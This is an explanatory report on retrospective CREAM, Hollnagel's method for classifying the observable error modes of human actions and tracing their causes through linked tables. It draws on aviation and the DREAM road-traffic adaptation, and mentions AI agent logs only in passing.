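# Retrospective CREAM: classifying error modes and their causes in accident analysis, and its use for AI agent failures

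## What retrospective CREAM is and where it came from

Erik Hollnagel's *Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM)* (1998) introduced a method for analysing how people's actions go wrong in complex technical work, such as running a nuclear power plant or a railway. An analyst can use CREAM to predict failures or to look for causes after an accident. In the second use, called retrospective analysis, the analyst first classifies what somebody observably did wrong, then works back through tables of permitted connections to factors in the person, the technology and the organisation that may have contributed.

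A parable at the start of *Behind Human Error* (1994), by Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, shows why people would want such a procedure. A man runs a machine that requires him to enter one number when its screen flashes A and another when it flashes B. One day he enters the A number when the screen flashes B, and the machine blows up when it should have shut down. Many people blame "operator error" and look no further. Reformers point to design, workload and competing goals, and shift the blame to the managers and designers. The managers and designers protest that they had deadlines and could not have foreseen the result. The reformers have no ready answer when the managers ask what they should do differently next time and how anyone can know that the proposed fixes will be worth their cost.

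"Operator error" is true in this story but useless, because it only restates that a person did something and it ended badly. The phrase would fit equally well if the two cues looked alike, if nobody had trained the man on B, or if he had been awake for twenty hours, and each of those calls for a different repair. "Agent error" is just as useless in the log of an AI agent (a language model that acts in several steps through tools, with limited human direction). The parable's criticism of the reformers is also fair, since "the organisation did it" is as empty as "the operator did it" until somebody can show how a particular decision by a manager led to a particular wrong number. Woods and colleagues hold that an erroneous action is a symptom and should be the start of an investigation. CREAM is one proposal for continuing that investigation in a disciplined way.

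"Operator error" is an extreme case of a flat label, a category attached to an incident with no stated relation to other categories or to a chain of causes. Suppose a delivery firm stamps its returned parcels "wrong address". The firm can count the stamps to measure the size of the problem, but it can't tell from a stamp whether the customer mistyped the street, the order form cut off the flat number, or the driver misread a smudged label. A second stamp, "driver in a hurry", adds little because it doesn't show whether the hurry caused the driver to misread the label. In a linked scheme, the firm would record that the parcel went to the wrong door, then the misread label as a possible reason, then the smudge or the hurry as a possible reason for the misreading, with evidence at each step.

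### Human reliability analysis and the two uses of the method

CREAM grew out of human reliability analysis (HRA), which estimates how likely people are to fail at the tasks on which a plant's safety depends. Engineers feed these estimates into a probabilistic safety assessment, which calculates the risk of the whole plant from the chances that its pumps, valves and people will fail. Engineers developed most of the early HRA methods in the first years of the 1980s, according to *State Misinterpretation in Flight Crew Behaviour* (Baxter, 2000), a thesis that applied CREAM to aviation incidents. Many of these methods had no underlying model of human performance and sorted actions only into successes and failures. Dissatisfaction with them was public by 1990, when an editorial by Dougherty in the journal *Reliability Engineering and System Safety* set off a debate about whether HRA needed a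 new generation of methods.

Psychologists, meanwhile, studied errors to explain them and took little part in the engineers' forecasting. According to the abstract of *Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM)*, the two fields had different backgrounds and too little exchange between them. Hollnagel's remedy was to use one set of categories for both. If accident investigators and risk assessors classify failures in the same way, findings from an accident can be used to correct later risk estimates. If their categories differ, someone has to translate the findings first, which usually doesn't happen.

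Hollnagel presented CREAM as a "second generation" method. *Human error analysis*, by Moura, Beer and colleagues, groups it with two other techniques whose designers treated the context of a task as the fundamental element. Earlier methods had put more weight on the task itself and on a supposed inherent probability of human error. This difference also matters for accident analysis, because an investigator who believes that people fail at some inherent rate has little reason to ask what caused a particular failure.

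CREAM can be used to predict failures or, retrospectively, to explain them. To predict, the analyst identifies the parts of a job that depend on thinking, describes the working conditions, and asks which failures those conditions make likely and with what consequences. In retrospective use, the analyst starts from a wrong action that somebody has already taken and works backwards to its causes. Both uses share the same categories, but someone making a prediction has to consider every failure the task allows, while an investigator knows the outcome and can use the surviving records and witnesses to rule out possibilities. Baxter points out that the common performance conditions, CREAM's short list of features describing the context of work (such as available time and training), play a larger part in prediction. *Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM)* has nine chapters, of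 which one covers the retrospective search for causes and two cover prediction, the second of them devoted to quantifying it. This report covers only the retrospective use, which yields no probabilities.

### Phenotype and genotype

The scheme is older than the book. In his 1993 paper "The phenotype of erroneous actions", Hollnagel argued that existing lists of human errors failed to separate an error's manifestation from its cause. He attributed this to a reliance on subjective evidence, in which the two are already mixed.

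The psychologist James Reason's well-known 1990 list of errors illustrates the difficulty. It classifies errors by their mental causes: slips of attention during a familiar task, misapplied rules, and missing knowledge. *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) describes the types of slip that Reason distinguished. One type, "perceptual confusion", is performing the right action on the wrong target because the two targets look alike. An observer could see that the target was wrong, but not that the resemblance caused the error. An analyst who chooses "perceptual confusion" therefore records both an observation and an explanation, and a later reader who doubts the explanation cannot easily separate the two.

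Hollnagel took his remedy from biology, where an organism's phenotype is its observable characteristics and its genotype is its genetic constitution. The phenotype of an erroneous action is its observable form, which CREAM calls the error mode. The genotype is the cause, or more cautiously, a class of factor that may have contributed. In the parable, the phenotype is the wrong number at the B cue. Everyone in the crowd could have agreed on that, and they argued only about the genotypes.

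The analogy with genetics works well in that genes produce visible traits only together with an environment, and a lapse of attention produces an accident only in surroundings that allow it. The same lapse can lead to a late action on one occasion and a missed action on another, so the analyst cannot tell the cause from the form of the error. In *Manual for DREAM Version 3.2*, which covers the road-traffic adaptation of CREAM, Ljung Aust, Habibovic and colleagues (2012) add that accidents all look somewhat different but share one general set of possible contributing factors. The analogy fails in that a geneticist can sequence a genotype, while an accident investigator mostly has to infer the causes of an error.

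Investigators also have a practical reason to keep the visible form separate and classify it first. Ljung Aust and colleagues recommend describing the driver's loss of control in terms of time, space and energy, because investigators who start from physical terms find it easier not to argue about whose fault it was.

The 1993 paper developed the observable half of the scheme, the phenotypes. These were departures from a plan, such as starting an action too late, leaving it out or repeating it. Spotting them means comparing actions with the plan, so they suited automatic monitoring. Bolton notes that researchers have since used them mainly to detect errors and to generate them in task models. Hollnagel also published a book in 1993, *Human Reliability Analysis: Context and Control*, which supplied the model of human performance. He developed the classification further with Marsden in the mid-1990s,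 and they published a report in 1996. The 1998 book then linked the observable forms to tables of causes and gave step-by-step instructions for moving between them.

Bolton objects that schemes of this kind classify both error modes and causes without accounting for the connection between them. Taken literally, this is too strong, since CREAM has tables designed to connect the two. But the tables only record which factors may contribute to which others. They don't explain how, say, inattention leads to a skipped step at one point in a task and a repeated step at another. Baxter remarks that a strictly causal reading of the connections is slightly stronger than Hollnagel intended, so the gap Bolton found is at least partly deliberate.

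### Ordinary performance and three sources of causes

Baxter describes the view behind CREAM as holding that no part of a human being is an error generator. On this view, people usually go wrong by doing something sensible in a situation that resembles, but does not quite match, the one they believe they are in. The man in the parable had presumably entered the A number correctly many times. Woods and colleagues make the general claim that the same factors govern expertise and error. Fast recognition of familiar patterns makes an experienced operator good at the job, but it also leads the operator astray when a pattern is only nearly familiar.

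If that is right, an inquiry can hardly ever stop at "he was careless". The analyst has to find out what made the action look reasonable at the time, or what made the right action hard. It also means that judging an action "wrong" depends on hindsight. Baxter, following earlier work by Woods, warns that people nearly always judge an action erroneous after learning how things turned out.

Hollnagel combined this view with a simple account of thinking, the contextual control model, in which a person's performance depends on their competence and how much control they have over the situation. The model has no fixed order of mental steps, so the causes in CREAM form a network.

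If actions go wrong because of a mismatch between person and situation, the search for causes has to cover both. CREAM groups causes under person, technology and organisation. The person category covers failures of observing, interpreting and planning, along with states such as fatigue. Technology includes broken equipment and poor displays, and organisation includes training, communication and working conditions. The boundaries are partly a matter of convention (written procedures count as technology, and workplace noise as organisation), but this matters little because a single chain of causes can cross all three categories. In the road-traffic version, the categories are the driver, the vehicle, and the traffic environment together with the organisations that shape roads and cars. Ljung Aust and colleagues give the example of a car that skids on oil from an earlier spill, which may have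 happened somewhere else. An account confined to the driver would miss the spill.

Classifications built on models of the individual mind miss some of the human factors in accidents. Baxter describes a 1997 study in which Wiegmann and Shappell reclassified the US Navy's aviation accidents using three established models of human error. The models revealed meaningful trends, but several human factors did not fit any of them. The two researchers concluded that the field needed a more comprehensive scheme that also covered crew coordination, physiological factors, and the organisation and environment around the aircraft. Baxter chose CREAM for his own incidents largely to cover these missing factors.

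In a 2012 disclaimer on his page *CREAM*, Hollnagel calls the method obsolete because it looks at how actions fail instead of how performance varies, concentrates on the human, who is only one component of the system, and indirectly supports the concept of "error", which he regards as empty. He now prefers his later method, FRAM (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method), which models how the ordinary variability of many functions can combine. *State of science*, a review of changing perspectives on human error, similarly concludes that researchers must move beyond individual error to the failure of whole systems.

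The charge about the human component needs qualifying, because CREAM's tables of causes also include technology and organisation, so an analysis need not end with a person. But it always starts from something a person did. CREAM has no error mode for a valve that sticks or a board that cuts the maintenance budget, so these can enter only as reasons for a person's action. This is a serious defect when an accident involves no clear wrong action. It matters much less to an investigator who has identified a wrong action and wants to trace its causes without guessing.

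### The four working parts

Retrospective CREAM consists of error modes, cause categories, links and stop rules. Error modes are the observable forms a wrong action can take, such as too late, too far or on the wrong object. Cause categories, called genotypes, are classes of factors, usually inferred, that may have contributed to an error mode.

A link is an entry in the tables that lets the analyst name one category as the antecedent of another. An antecedent is a factor that precedes an effect, called the consequent, and may explain it. The same factor can be both. Suppose the man in the parable entered the wrong number because he missed the change of cue, and missed it because a colleague was talking to him. The missed change is then the antecedent of the wrong number and the consequent of the distraction.

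Retrospective CREAM needs stop rules because its categories form a network. In a hierarchy, the analysis ends at the top or the bottom. A network has neither, so the analyst can always look for another cause, such as why the colleague was talking, and then why the rota put the two of them in the same room. A stop rule sets a condition for ending a branch of the analysis, so that the end does not depend on when the analyst gets tired or finds someone to blame.

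None of the four parts contains facts about an accident. Ljung Aust and colleagues write that their version organises explanations but does not provide them, and that the analyst may use a category only if evidence from the case supports it. They point out that investigators still need to visit the scene and interview the drivers because the scheme cannot explain why accidents happen.

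## Error modes: classifying what was observably done wrong

Retrospective CREAM has eight error modes, and the analyst starts by choosing the one that best fits the wrong action. The table gives an example of each mode for a worker who fills a tank by connecting a hose, opening a valve, starting a pump and stopping the pump when the tank is full.

| Error mode | Variants | Example |
|---|---|---|
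| Timing | Too early, too late, omitted | The worker starts the pump before the all-clear signal |
| Duration | Too long, too short | The worker keeps the pump running after the tank is full |
| Force | Too much, too little | The worker tightens the hose coupling until the thread strips |
| Distance | Too far, too short | The worker turns the valve handle only half as far as necessary |
| Speed | Too fast, too slow | The worker opens the valve so fast that the surge splits the hose |
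| Direction | Wrong direction, wrong kind of movement | The worker turns the handle towards "closed" when trying to open it |
| Object | Neighbouring, similar or unrelated object | The worker opens the valve of the next tank |
| Sequence | Omission, jump forward, jump backward, repetition, reversal, irrelevant action | The worker starts the pump and only then opens the valve |

*Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM)* sorts the eight error modes into actions at the wrong time (timing and duration), of the wrong type (force, distance, speed and direction), on the wrong object, and in the wrong place in a sequence. The variants come from Baxter's tables for airline incidents and from a tutoring program that monitors trainees as they practise procedures in a simulated workplace. Trinh, Buche and colleagues (2009) built Hollnagel's categories into that program in *Modeling of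 Errors Realized by a Human Learner in Virtual Environment*.

Omission appears twice in the table, under timing and under sequence. Timing describes a single action, while sequence describes an action's place among others, so a worker who never opens the valve has both failed to act in time and skipped a step. Trinh and colleagues record both. The overlap hardly matters in one accident, but anyone counting error modes across many accidents has to decide beforehand how to treat omissions.

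The list of error modes is short because a physical action can vary in only so many ways. It has a start time, a duration, a force, a distance, a speed and a direction, and it acts on some object. Most of these can go wrong only by being too much or too little. Ljung Aust and colleagues likewise argue that a few categories can cover the behaviour that precedes any traffic accident, because every accident takes place in time and space and involves moving mass.

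Describing an error in physical terms also lets investigators postpone the argument about blame. Two investigators who disagree about whether a driver was reckless can still agree that he entered the curve too fast.

Unlike the other error modes, sequence doesn't describe a physical quantity. An analyst has to know the right order to see that a step came at the wrong point, so the sequence mode presupposes a procedure. The worker at the tank has a procedure, but a driver mostly doesn't, which may be why DREAM 3.2 (the Driving Reliability and Error Analysis Method, the road-traffic version of CREAM) has no sequence mode. It also has no duration mode, so it has six error modes in total.

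### Simple and compound errors

Hollnagel's 1993 list of phenotypes covered only time and order. In Bolton's account, the list has nine simple phenotypes, which an observer can detect from a single action in a plan: starting too early, starting too late, finishing too early, finishing too late, omission, jumping forward, jumping backward, repetition, and intrusion (doing something unplanned). It also has eight compound phenotypes, each made up of several simple ones.

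A reversal, for instance, consists of a skip and a jump backward. Suppose the worker connects the hose, starts the pump and then opens the valve. When the pump starts, an observer can see only a skip, which becomes a reversal once the worker goes back and opens the valve. If the hose had burst in between, the observer would have recorded a skip, even though the worker had done the same thing up to then, probably for the same reason. Whether the error is labelled a reversal therefore depends on how long the observer could keep watching.

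CREAM drops this layering and lists reversal alongside omission as a variant of sequence. This makes it easy to forget that identifying a reversal takes two observations, one of a step done too early and one of the skipped step done after it. The program by Trinh and colleagues assigns "reversal" as soon as a trainee performs the step after the one that is due, so a trainee who never returns to the skipped step gets the same label as one who does it next.

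The 1993 list also includes a term that sounds psychological but is defined by observable actions. Hollnagel's "capture" means performing part of another action sequence in the wrong place, as when somebody driving to the shops takes the turns for the office. An analyst can establish this from a record of the turns, whereas Reason's "double capture slip" and "perceptual confusion" include a mental cause in their definitions.

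### Choosing the moment to classify

An accident usually includes several actions that could count as the wrong one. For example, a driver may pull out to overtake, notice an oncoming car late, brake too softly and steer the wrong way. The analyst has to decide which of these to classify before choosing an error mode.

Ljung Aust and colleagues divide an accident into four phases: normal driving, a discontinuity in which the demands suddenly exceed what the driver and car can handle, an emergency in which time and space to respond are limited, and the crash. Drivers adapt by constantly adjusting their speed and distance to keep a safety margin. Under the rule Ljung Aust and colleagues use, the analyst classifies the first observable effect of the driver's failure to adapt in the discontinuity phase. For the overtaking driver, the analyst classifies the pulling out and records any emergency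 braking or steering separately, as an attempted recovery.

The analyst examines each road user separately and classifies each one's action at a specific moment. When an overtaking car meets an oncoming one, the manual recommends classifying the overtaking driver's action when he leaves his lane, and the oncoming driver's when the other car enters hers. If a driver runs a red light and then hits somebody in the junction, the analysis starts at the light. In a near miss, the analyst classifies the action just before the evasive manoeuvre.

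The recommendation for rear-end collisions fits the general rule less well. The analyst is supposed to choose the point when the driver has no time or space left to avoid the crash. But a driver who has followed the car in front too closely for ten minutes has been showing an observable effect the whole time, and the recommended point comes only at the end of that period.

Version 3.2 added precipitating events to fix the moment more precisely. Ljung Aust and colleagues define a precipitating event as the action or state of the environment that began the critical sequence. The labels describe how the vehicles moved, such as "other vehicle entering intersection", and leave out what the driver under study did or failed to do and who caused the conflict. By contrast, the accident codes in GIDAS, a German database of closely investigated crashes, sometimes require the analyst to decide first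 which driver was responsible.

Precipitating events help analysts identify when control was lost, but not necessarily which error mode to choose. Suppose an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane. The manual places the loss of control at the instant the other car starts to cross, and suggests the error mode "too short distance" because the gap to the side has shrunk. Its separate advice for a driver who meets an overtaking car gives the same moment but recommends different error modes: late action, no action or too high speed. The manual presents precipitating events as a provisional addition, to be removed if they hinder practical work.

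### When several error modes fit

Even when the moment is clear, more than one error mode may be defensible. Ljung Aust and colleagues discuss a car that hits an oncoming car while overtaking. The analyst could classify the error as one of timing, because the driver pulled out too early or too late; distance, because the stretch of free road was too short; or speed, because the car was too slow to get past in time.

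The manual adds that the driver was doing 160 km/h where the limit was 110, close to the crest of an uphill slope. "Too low speed" therefore looks wrong, since the car had more than enough speed to overtake. "Too short distance" fits better because the free road did run out. But driving schools teach people not to overtake without a clear view of enough road, and the crest blocked the view. The manual's preferred error mode is therefore timing, with the variant "too early action", because the driver pulled out before he could see that the road was free.

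The extra facts about speed and slope rule out only "too low speed". The choice between distance and timing depends on a rule of good driving. The manual includes this rule in its definition of premature overtaking, which refers to leaving the lane before a long enough stretch of road is visible. So the error mode is less purely physical than the terms time, space and energy suggest. The discussion also leaves out "too high speed", although the driver was 50 km/h over the limit and a slower driver would have had longer to react. Another investigator could reasonably have chosen that error mode.

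### Whether the error mode points to a cause

Ljung Aust and colleagues can accept this looseness because every error mode in DREAM 3.2 leads to the same twelve general causes, among them missed observation, misjudgement of the situation, fatigue and equipment failure. An analyst who picks distance when timing would have been better can still reach all twelve. A poor choice distorts only the counts of error modes across accidents.

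The error mode does not help the analyst find the cause. The analyst starts with the same twelve candidate causes whether a driver pressed the wrong pedal or took a curve too fast, even though one of the twelve, a strong side wind, is an odd explanation for pressing the wrong pedal. In the manual's wrong-pedal case, a 67-year-old woman leaving a parking space presses the accelerator instead of the brake and hits a parked car. The analyst records "adjacent object" and has to stop there, because none of the twelve causes fits what the investigators know. A list of causes specific to wrong-object errors might have prompted someone to ask about the pedal layout.

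Hollnagel's 1998 tables very probably gave different causes for different error modes, since two adaptations of them do. Baxter's tables list an ambiguous or incorrect label as a direct cause of errors in force, distance, direction and object, but not of errors in timing or sequence. For force, distance and direction, they also list a conflict of conventions, which would cover a tap that opens the opposite way from most taps.

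Trinh and colleagues also stored a separate list of causes for each mode. When they limited their program to person-related causes, it ranked memory failure and faulty diagnosis highest for sequence errors, and performance variability and wrong identification highest for wrong-object errors. When they limited it to organisational causes, it traced both modes to noise that had disrupted communication. Their lists were suited to virtual training and included causes such as virtual reality sickness, so not all the entries are Hollnagel's.

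Separate lists of causes make the error mode informative, but they also mean that an analyst who chooses the wrong mode can miss a cause. Suppose the worker opens the valve of the next tank because somebody has labelled the two valves badly. An analyst who codes this as "object" finds the bad label among the direct causes in Baxter's table, but one who codes it as an irrelevant action under "sequence" doesn't, and may miss the label unless a longer chain of causes leads there.

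A shared list looks safer for driving, where the overtaking case shows how hard the choice can be. The separate lists are probably worth the risk for work at a control panel, because the record often shows exactly which button the operator pressed.

Even when analysts use the same list, the causes they find depend on which moment they classify. For example, a driver might pull out and only then see the other car. An analyst who classifies the pulling out would record a missed observation as a cause, while one who classifies the late braking would record a late observation.

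### People who did nothing wrong

Some people involved in accidents have done nothing wrong, such as a driver who is hit from behind after stopping at the end of a queue. Neither DREAM 3.2 nor the lists used by Baxter and by Trinh and colleagues have a "no erroneous action" category for such cases. Under DREAM's rules, the analyst codes this driver as "no action", whether or not he had the time or space to act.

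This is literally true, since he took no avoiding action. But it gives him the same label as a driver who failed to brake for a car in plain view, and anyone who later counts the cases can't tell the two apart.

Adding a "no erroneous action" category would create new problems. The search for causes starts from an error mode, so choosing this category would end the analysis before any causes were sought. The analyst would also have to decide who was innocent at the first step, a question the physical categories were supposed to postpone. A category such as "no room to act" would work better because it separates the two drivers without judging either.

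In a harder case from the manual by Ljung Aust and colleagues, a man has just had his car rustproofed and wants to keep dust off the new coating. He drives at 50 km/h on a motorway with a 110 km/h limit, keeping as far to the right as he can. Behind him, one driver pulls out to overtake, and another swerves around that driver on the left shoulder, skids and hits the slow car in the side. The analyst gives the slow driver the error mode "too low speed" because he was driving more slowly than other drivers could expect.

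People drive slowly on motorways every day, and nobody classifies it as an error unless there is a crash, so the objection that an analyst needs hindsight to call an action erroneous is strong in this case. It is weaker where a written procedure exists. The program by Trinh and colleagues detects a trainee's skipped step by comparing the trainee's actions with the correct plan, without any information about whether harm followed. "Too slow" and "too early" often have no such plan, so the analyst should write down the standard, such as the normal speed of traffic on that road. A reader can then judge whether somebody who hadn't heard about the crash would have called the driving wrong.

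## Cause categories and the links between them

After choosing an error mode, the analyst turns to the tables of causes, which are much longer than the list of error modes. Baxter's aviation version of CREAM has 53 general cause categories in 14 groups, and DREAM 3.2 has 52 categories in 16 groups. The table below shows CREAM's own groups, with examples from the aviation version.

| Source | Group | Examples of categories |
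|---|---|---|
| Person | Observation | Observation missed, false observation, wrong identification |
| Person | Interpretation | Faulty diagnosis, decision error, delayed interpretation |
| Person | Planning | Inadequate plan, priority error |
| Person | Execution | None (the error modes cover it) |
| Person | Temporary factors | Fatigue, distraction, memory failure |
| Person | Permanent factors | Functional impairment, cognitive bias |
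| Technology | Equipment | Equipment failure, software fault |
| Technology | Procedures | Inadequate procedure, procedure violation |
| Technology | Temporary interface problems | Ambiguous information, incomplete information |
| Technology | Permanent interface problems | Mislabelling, controls out of reach |
| Organisation | Communication | Communication failure, missing information |
| Organisation | Organisation | Maintenance failure, design failure, social pressure |
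| Organisation | Training | Insufficient skills, insufficient knowledge |
| Organisation | Ambient conditions | Temperature, sound, illumination |
| Organisation | Working conditions | Excessive demand, irregular working hours |

Execution has no causes of its own because a failure of execution is the wrong action itself, which the analyst has already classified.

Some placements are odd. For example, Baxter puts "procedure violation" with the procedures, under technology, so if two pilots chat during a phase of flight when the rules forbid it, their breach counts as a technological cause. This does no harm in a single case, since the analyst can still ask why they were chatting. But totals by person, technology and organisation will attribute some of the crews' actions to technology.

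### Inside one group: the missed observation

The category "observation missed" shows how the entries work. Suppose the worker from the earlier example keeps the pump running after the tank is full, and the analyst finds that he missed the signal to stop. CREAM lists two specific forms of this category. The worker may have overlooked a cue that should have started an action, such as a "tank full" light, or a measurement in the middle of a sequence, such as the rising level on a gauge. Baxter added a third form for aviation, missing an event while monitoring.

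The analyst then looks for a reason. The generic table offers five general antecedents and four specific ones.

| Antecedent | Type | How it might explain the missed signal |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure | General | The bulb has burnt out |
| Faulty diagnosis | General | The worker believes the tank is half empty, so he doesn't look |
| Inadequate plan | General | He decided to fill two tanks at once and can watch only one |
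| Functional impairment | General | He is colour-blind and can't tell the red light from the green |
| Inattention | General | He is looking out of the window |
| Information overload | Specific | Forty lights on the panel change within a few seconds |
| Multiple signals | Specific | Another alarm goes off at the same moment |
| Noise | Specific | The pump drowns out the buzzer |
| Parallax | Specific | He reads the gauge from an angle and sees too low a level |

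A general antecedent needs an explanation of its own, so the analyst carries on from it. A specific antecedent ends the branch.

It isn't always obvious why a factor is classed as specific. Noise ends the branch here, but sound also appears among the ambient conditions as a general category. An analyst who records a pump's roar as "noise" can stop there, while one who reaches it by another route and records it as "sound" still has to ask why the place was so loud. In Baxter's tables, "inadequate training" is likewise a specific antecedent of an inadequate plan, although training has its own group of general categories. The line between general and specific partly reflects how far the tables were extended, so a specific cause may have further causes that the tables don't list.

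Many specific antecedents in DREAM 3.2 are narrower versions of the category they are supposed to explain. For example, "alcohol" is a specific antecedent of "under the influence of substances", but it only identifies the substance. Others are possible causes, as "sleep disorders" is for fatigue. The last link in a chain may therefore add detail without adding a cause, so the length of a chain is a poor measure of how deep the analysis went.

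### How the tables join

The tables connect because the same category can appear in one table as an antecedent and in another as a consequent. If the worker missed the light because the bulb didn't come on, the analyst notes "equipment failure" and looks it up as a consequent in the equipment table. That table lists power failure as one of the specific antecedents. The chain now goes from the pump that kept running to the missed light, the unlit bulb and the power failure.

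The tables form a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a category, and each arrow is a permitted link from an antecedent to its consequent. The analyst starts at an error mode and follows the arrows backwards.

In DREAM 3.2, fatigue can lead directly to an error mode such as bad timing. It can also lead to a missed, late or false observation, a misjudged time gap, a misjudged situation, and psychological stress. A hierarchy would lose most of these links because it would allow each category only one place.

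The contextual control model has no fixed order of mental steps, so failures of thinking need not follow one either. A failure to observe can cause a misjudgement or result from one.

The tables allow both, so they contain loops. A driver who believes that a junction is clear doesn't look to the left, and because he doesn't look, he goes on believing that it is clear. An analyst could in principle follow this loop forever, but Ljung Aust and colleagues reply that each step needs evidence and that a driver's states of mind last for some time, so the analyst soon runs out of separate states to record. The belief that the junction was clear five seconds before the crash and the same belief two seconds before it are separate events in the same category, so putting times on the events turns the loop into a sequence.

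Loops are less common than the theory might suggest. Following every link in the appendix to the DREAM 3.2 manual shows that all the loops are among five categories: missed observation, late observation, false observation, misjudgement of time gaps and misjudgement of situations. All links outside this group run only one way. Planning, for instance, has a single category, "priority error", for a driver who puts something else above arriving safely. A priority error can lead to a misjudged situation, but no misjudgement can lead to a priority error. If a driver decides to impress his passengers by driving fast because he wrongly thinks the road is empty, the tables have no link from his misjudgement to his decision. Yet the contextual control model specifically describes a loop between interpretation and planning.

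The network has no top level in the sense that no category has a fixed rank. Fatigue may be one step from the error in one accident and three steps in another. But 23 of the 52 categories in DREAM 3.2, including all twelve organisational ones, have no general antecedents. A branch that reaches one of these must end there or at a specific antecedent, if the tables offer one. For example, an analyst can trace a skid to reduced friction and then to inadequate road maintenance, but there is no category for the council that cut the maintenance budget.

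Ljung Aust and colleagues defend such limits as a practical choice. They argue that infinitely many factors could explain a crash, so a project should keep those its sponsors can act on. DREAM's original purpose was to support the design of systems that help drivers avoid accidents, and a car maker cannot rewrite traffic law. The choice is reasonable for a car maker, but it means that a lack of deep organisational causes in DREAM charts is not evidence that such causes are rare.

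### How many chains there are

If every category had five general antecedents, as "observation missed" has in CREAM, the analyst would have 5 possible causal chains after one step back, 25 after two and 125 after three.

DREAM 3.2 has longer lists. Timing has 12 general antecedents, missed observation has 25, and misjudgement of the situation has 23 in the manual's appendix (22 in the extract printed with the manual's worked example, which omits the expectation that a familiar road has not changed). Starting from timing, the lists in the appendix give 12 chains of one link, 116 of two and 371 of three, counting only general antecedents and including a few chains that loop. Twelve antecedents at every step would give 1,728 chains of three links, but the actual number is much lower because many branches end early.

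Investigators could not examine 371 chains separately, but one finding can rule out several at once. If they establish that the driver had slept well and felt alert, they can eliminate every chain that passes through fatigue.

The links narrow the search much more than you would expect from these numbers. If any of the 52 categories could precede any other, more than 130,000 chains of three different categories could lead to a late action. The tables rule out over 99 per cent of these before the analyst looks at any evidence. This saves the analyst a lot of work if the links are right, but if an important link is missing, the analyst can't record the true explanation, however good the evidence.

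The links also affect how soon each sort of cause can appear. Of the 12 direct antecedents of timing, nine concern the driver, two the vehicle and one the weather. Of the 116 chains of two links, 105 pass through a failure to observe or interpret something. An analyst who stops after one link will therefore nearly always end with a cause that concerns the driver, and can never end with an organisational one. In CREAM's list for a missed observation, four of the five general antecedents also concern the person, and the fifth is equipment failure.

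This order is partly sensible, because a bad shift pattern can make a driver brake late only by affecting the driver, for example by tiring him. But an analyst who stops before the second step can end up with a chart full of human failings, when the same evidence could have led back to the work schedule.

### Indirect antecedents

CREAM lets the analyst use an antecedent that is not linked directly to a consequent in some cases. Baxter explains that an antecedent is direct if it appears in the same row of the table as the consequent, and indirect if it appears in another row of the same table. Distraction, for example, is an indirect antecedent of a missed observation because it is a direct antecedent of a false observation and of a wrong identification, which are both in the same table as the missed observation. The analyst should try direct antecedents first because they are more closely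 related to the consequent.

This indirect link was important because in one of the two sequences that dominated Baxter's incidents, crews missed an observation while a competing task distracted them. If the generic table had allowed only direct antecedents, Baxter would have had to add the link himself or force those cases into "inattention".

Indirect antecedents make the search much larger, however. The observation table has nine different general antecedents, so an analyst who can also use antecedents from the other rows has nine candidates for a missed observation instead of five. If every step has nine candidates rather than five, three steps give 729 chains instead of 125. Many of the added links are also weak. For example, mislabelling explains well why somebody misidentified a valve, but it is a less natural reason for overlooking one.

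DREAM 2.1 still permitted indirect links. Practical work in Sweden and elsewhere in Europe then produced suggestions for improvement, and Wallén Warner, Ljung Aust and colleagues (2008) published the revised scheme as *Manual for DREAM 3.0, Driving Reliability and Error Analysis Method*. Version 3.0 dropped indirect links, and its designers instead recommended updating the tables continuously as new types of accident and new research findings appear.

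Ljung Aust and colleagues report this change without giving a reason, but a plausible one is that it makes coding more consistent. An indirect link is one analyst's decision about one case, and the next analyst may decide differently. A change to the table is public and makes the same link available to everyone who codes later cases. The drawback is that an analyst whose case doesn't fit the current table must either wait for a revision or leave the branch unfinished.

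### Adding categories and links

Baxter built a program that showed only the permitted antecedents of the item he had last selected, but let him fill gaps by adding new links when an incident required them. His tables now include causes that would not arise in a nuclear control room, such as "flight crew sight-seeing" as a reason for inattention.

Baxter argues that such additions don't require anyone to redo the earlier analyses, because a new entry is added only when an incident first requires it. This works for a single careful reader who adds an entry as soon as no existing one fits, but it is riskier when an existing category nearly fits. Before "sight-seeing" was added, an analyst might have recorded the cause as inattention. In a later count, the view from the cockpit would then seem to have begun distracting pilots only halfway through the reports.

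After adding or removing a category or changing a link in DREAM, the editor must check that each general consequent also appears somewhere as a general antecedent. If somebody added "phone ringing" to the tables with a list of its own causes but didn't list it as a possible cause of anything else, no analyst working backwards from an error mode would reach it. Ljung Aust and colleagues also require a clear definition for each new general category and examples for each new specific one, and they recommend leaving such changes to people who know the method well.

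All 52 categories in DREAM 3.2 pass this test, but two new categories linked only to each other would also pass, even though no error mode would lead to either of them. A stricter rule would require a path from every category to at least one error mode.

The rule also doesn't detect a missing link if the category still appears elsewhere. The manual states that all error modes lead to the same causes, but its appendix lists only ten antecedents each for distance and direction and twelve for each of the other four error modes. The two missing ones are missed observation and late observation. In the other lists these two come at the end, out of alphabetical order, so somebody probably added them later and overlooked two rows. If a driver leaves his lane because he missed a warning sign, an analyst can still reach the right explanation through "misjudgement of situation", but the chart will be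 one step longer than for a driver who braked too late for the same reason.

### What a link asserts

A link records what Ljung Aust and colleagues call a possible connection between two kinds of factor. The link from fatigue to missed observation, for example, doesn't mean that tired drivers usually miss things, or that a driver who missed something was probably tired. No link has a number attached, so the list of causes for a misjudged situation includes both potholes and alcohol without indicating which is more common.

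Each link also joins only two categories, so the links can't show whether two causes were both necessary or each sufficient alone. Suppose a tired driver misses a faded sign that he would have seen if he had been rested or if the paint had been fresh. A second driver also misses a faded sign, but his fatigue or the faded paint alone would have made him miss it. In both cases, the analyst can record fatigue and the faded sign as antecedents of the missed observation, and the charts will look the same. But repainting the sign would have helped only the first driver. The analyst has to explain this difference in the written comments.

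"Cause" may be too strong a word for some links, because Hollnagel wanted to allow for correct actions as well as failures. For example, a pilot might mishear an altitude, correctly dial in the number he heard, and level off at the wrong height. The correct dialling is a step between the two failures. But a correct action can come before or after almost anything. In theory, as Baxter notes, every category would therefore need "correct action" among its antecedents, and "correct action" would need every category among its own. The simple solution is to leave correct actions out, which links the misheard altitude directly to the wrong height as its cause. Hollnagel did not intend this strictly causal reading, but it does no harm here, since the pilot would have levelled off correctly if he had heard correctly.

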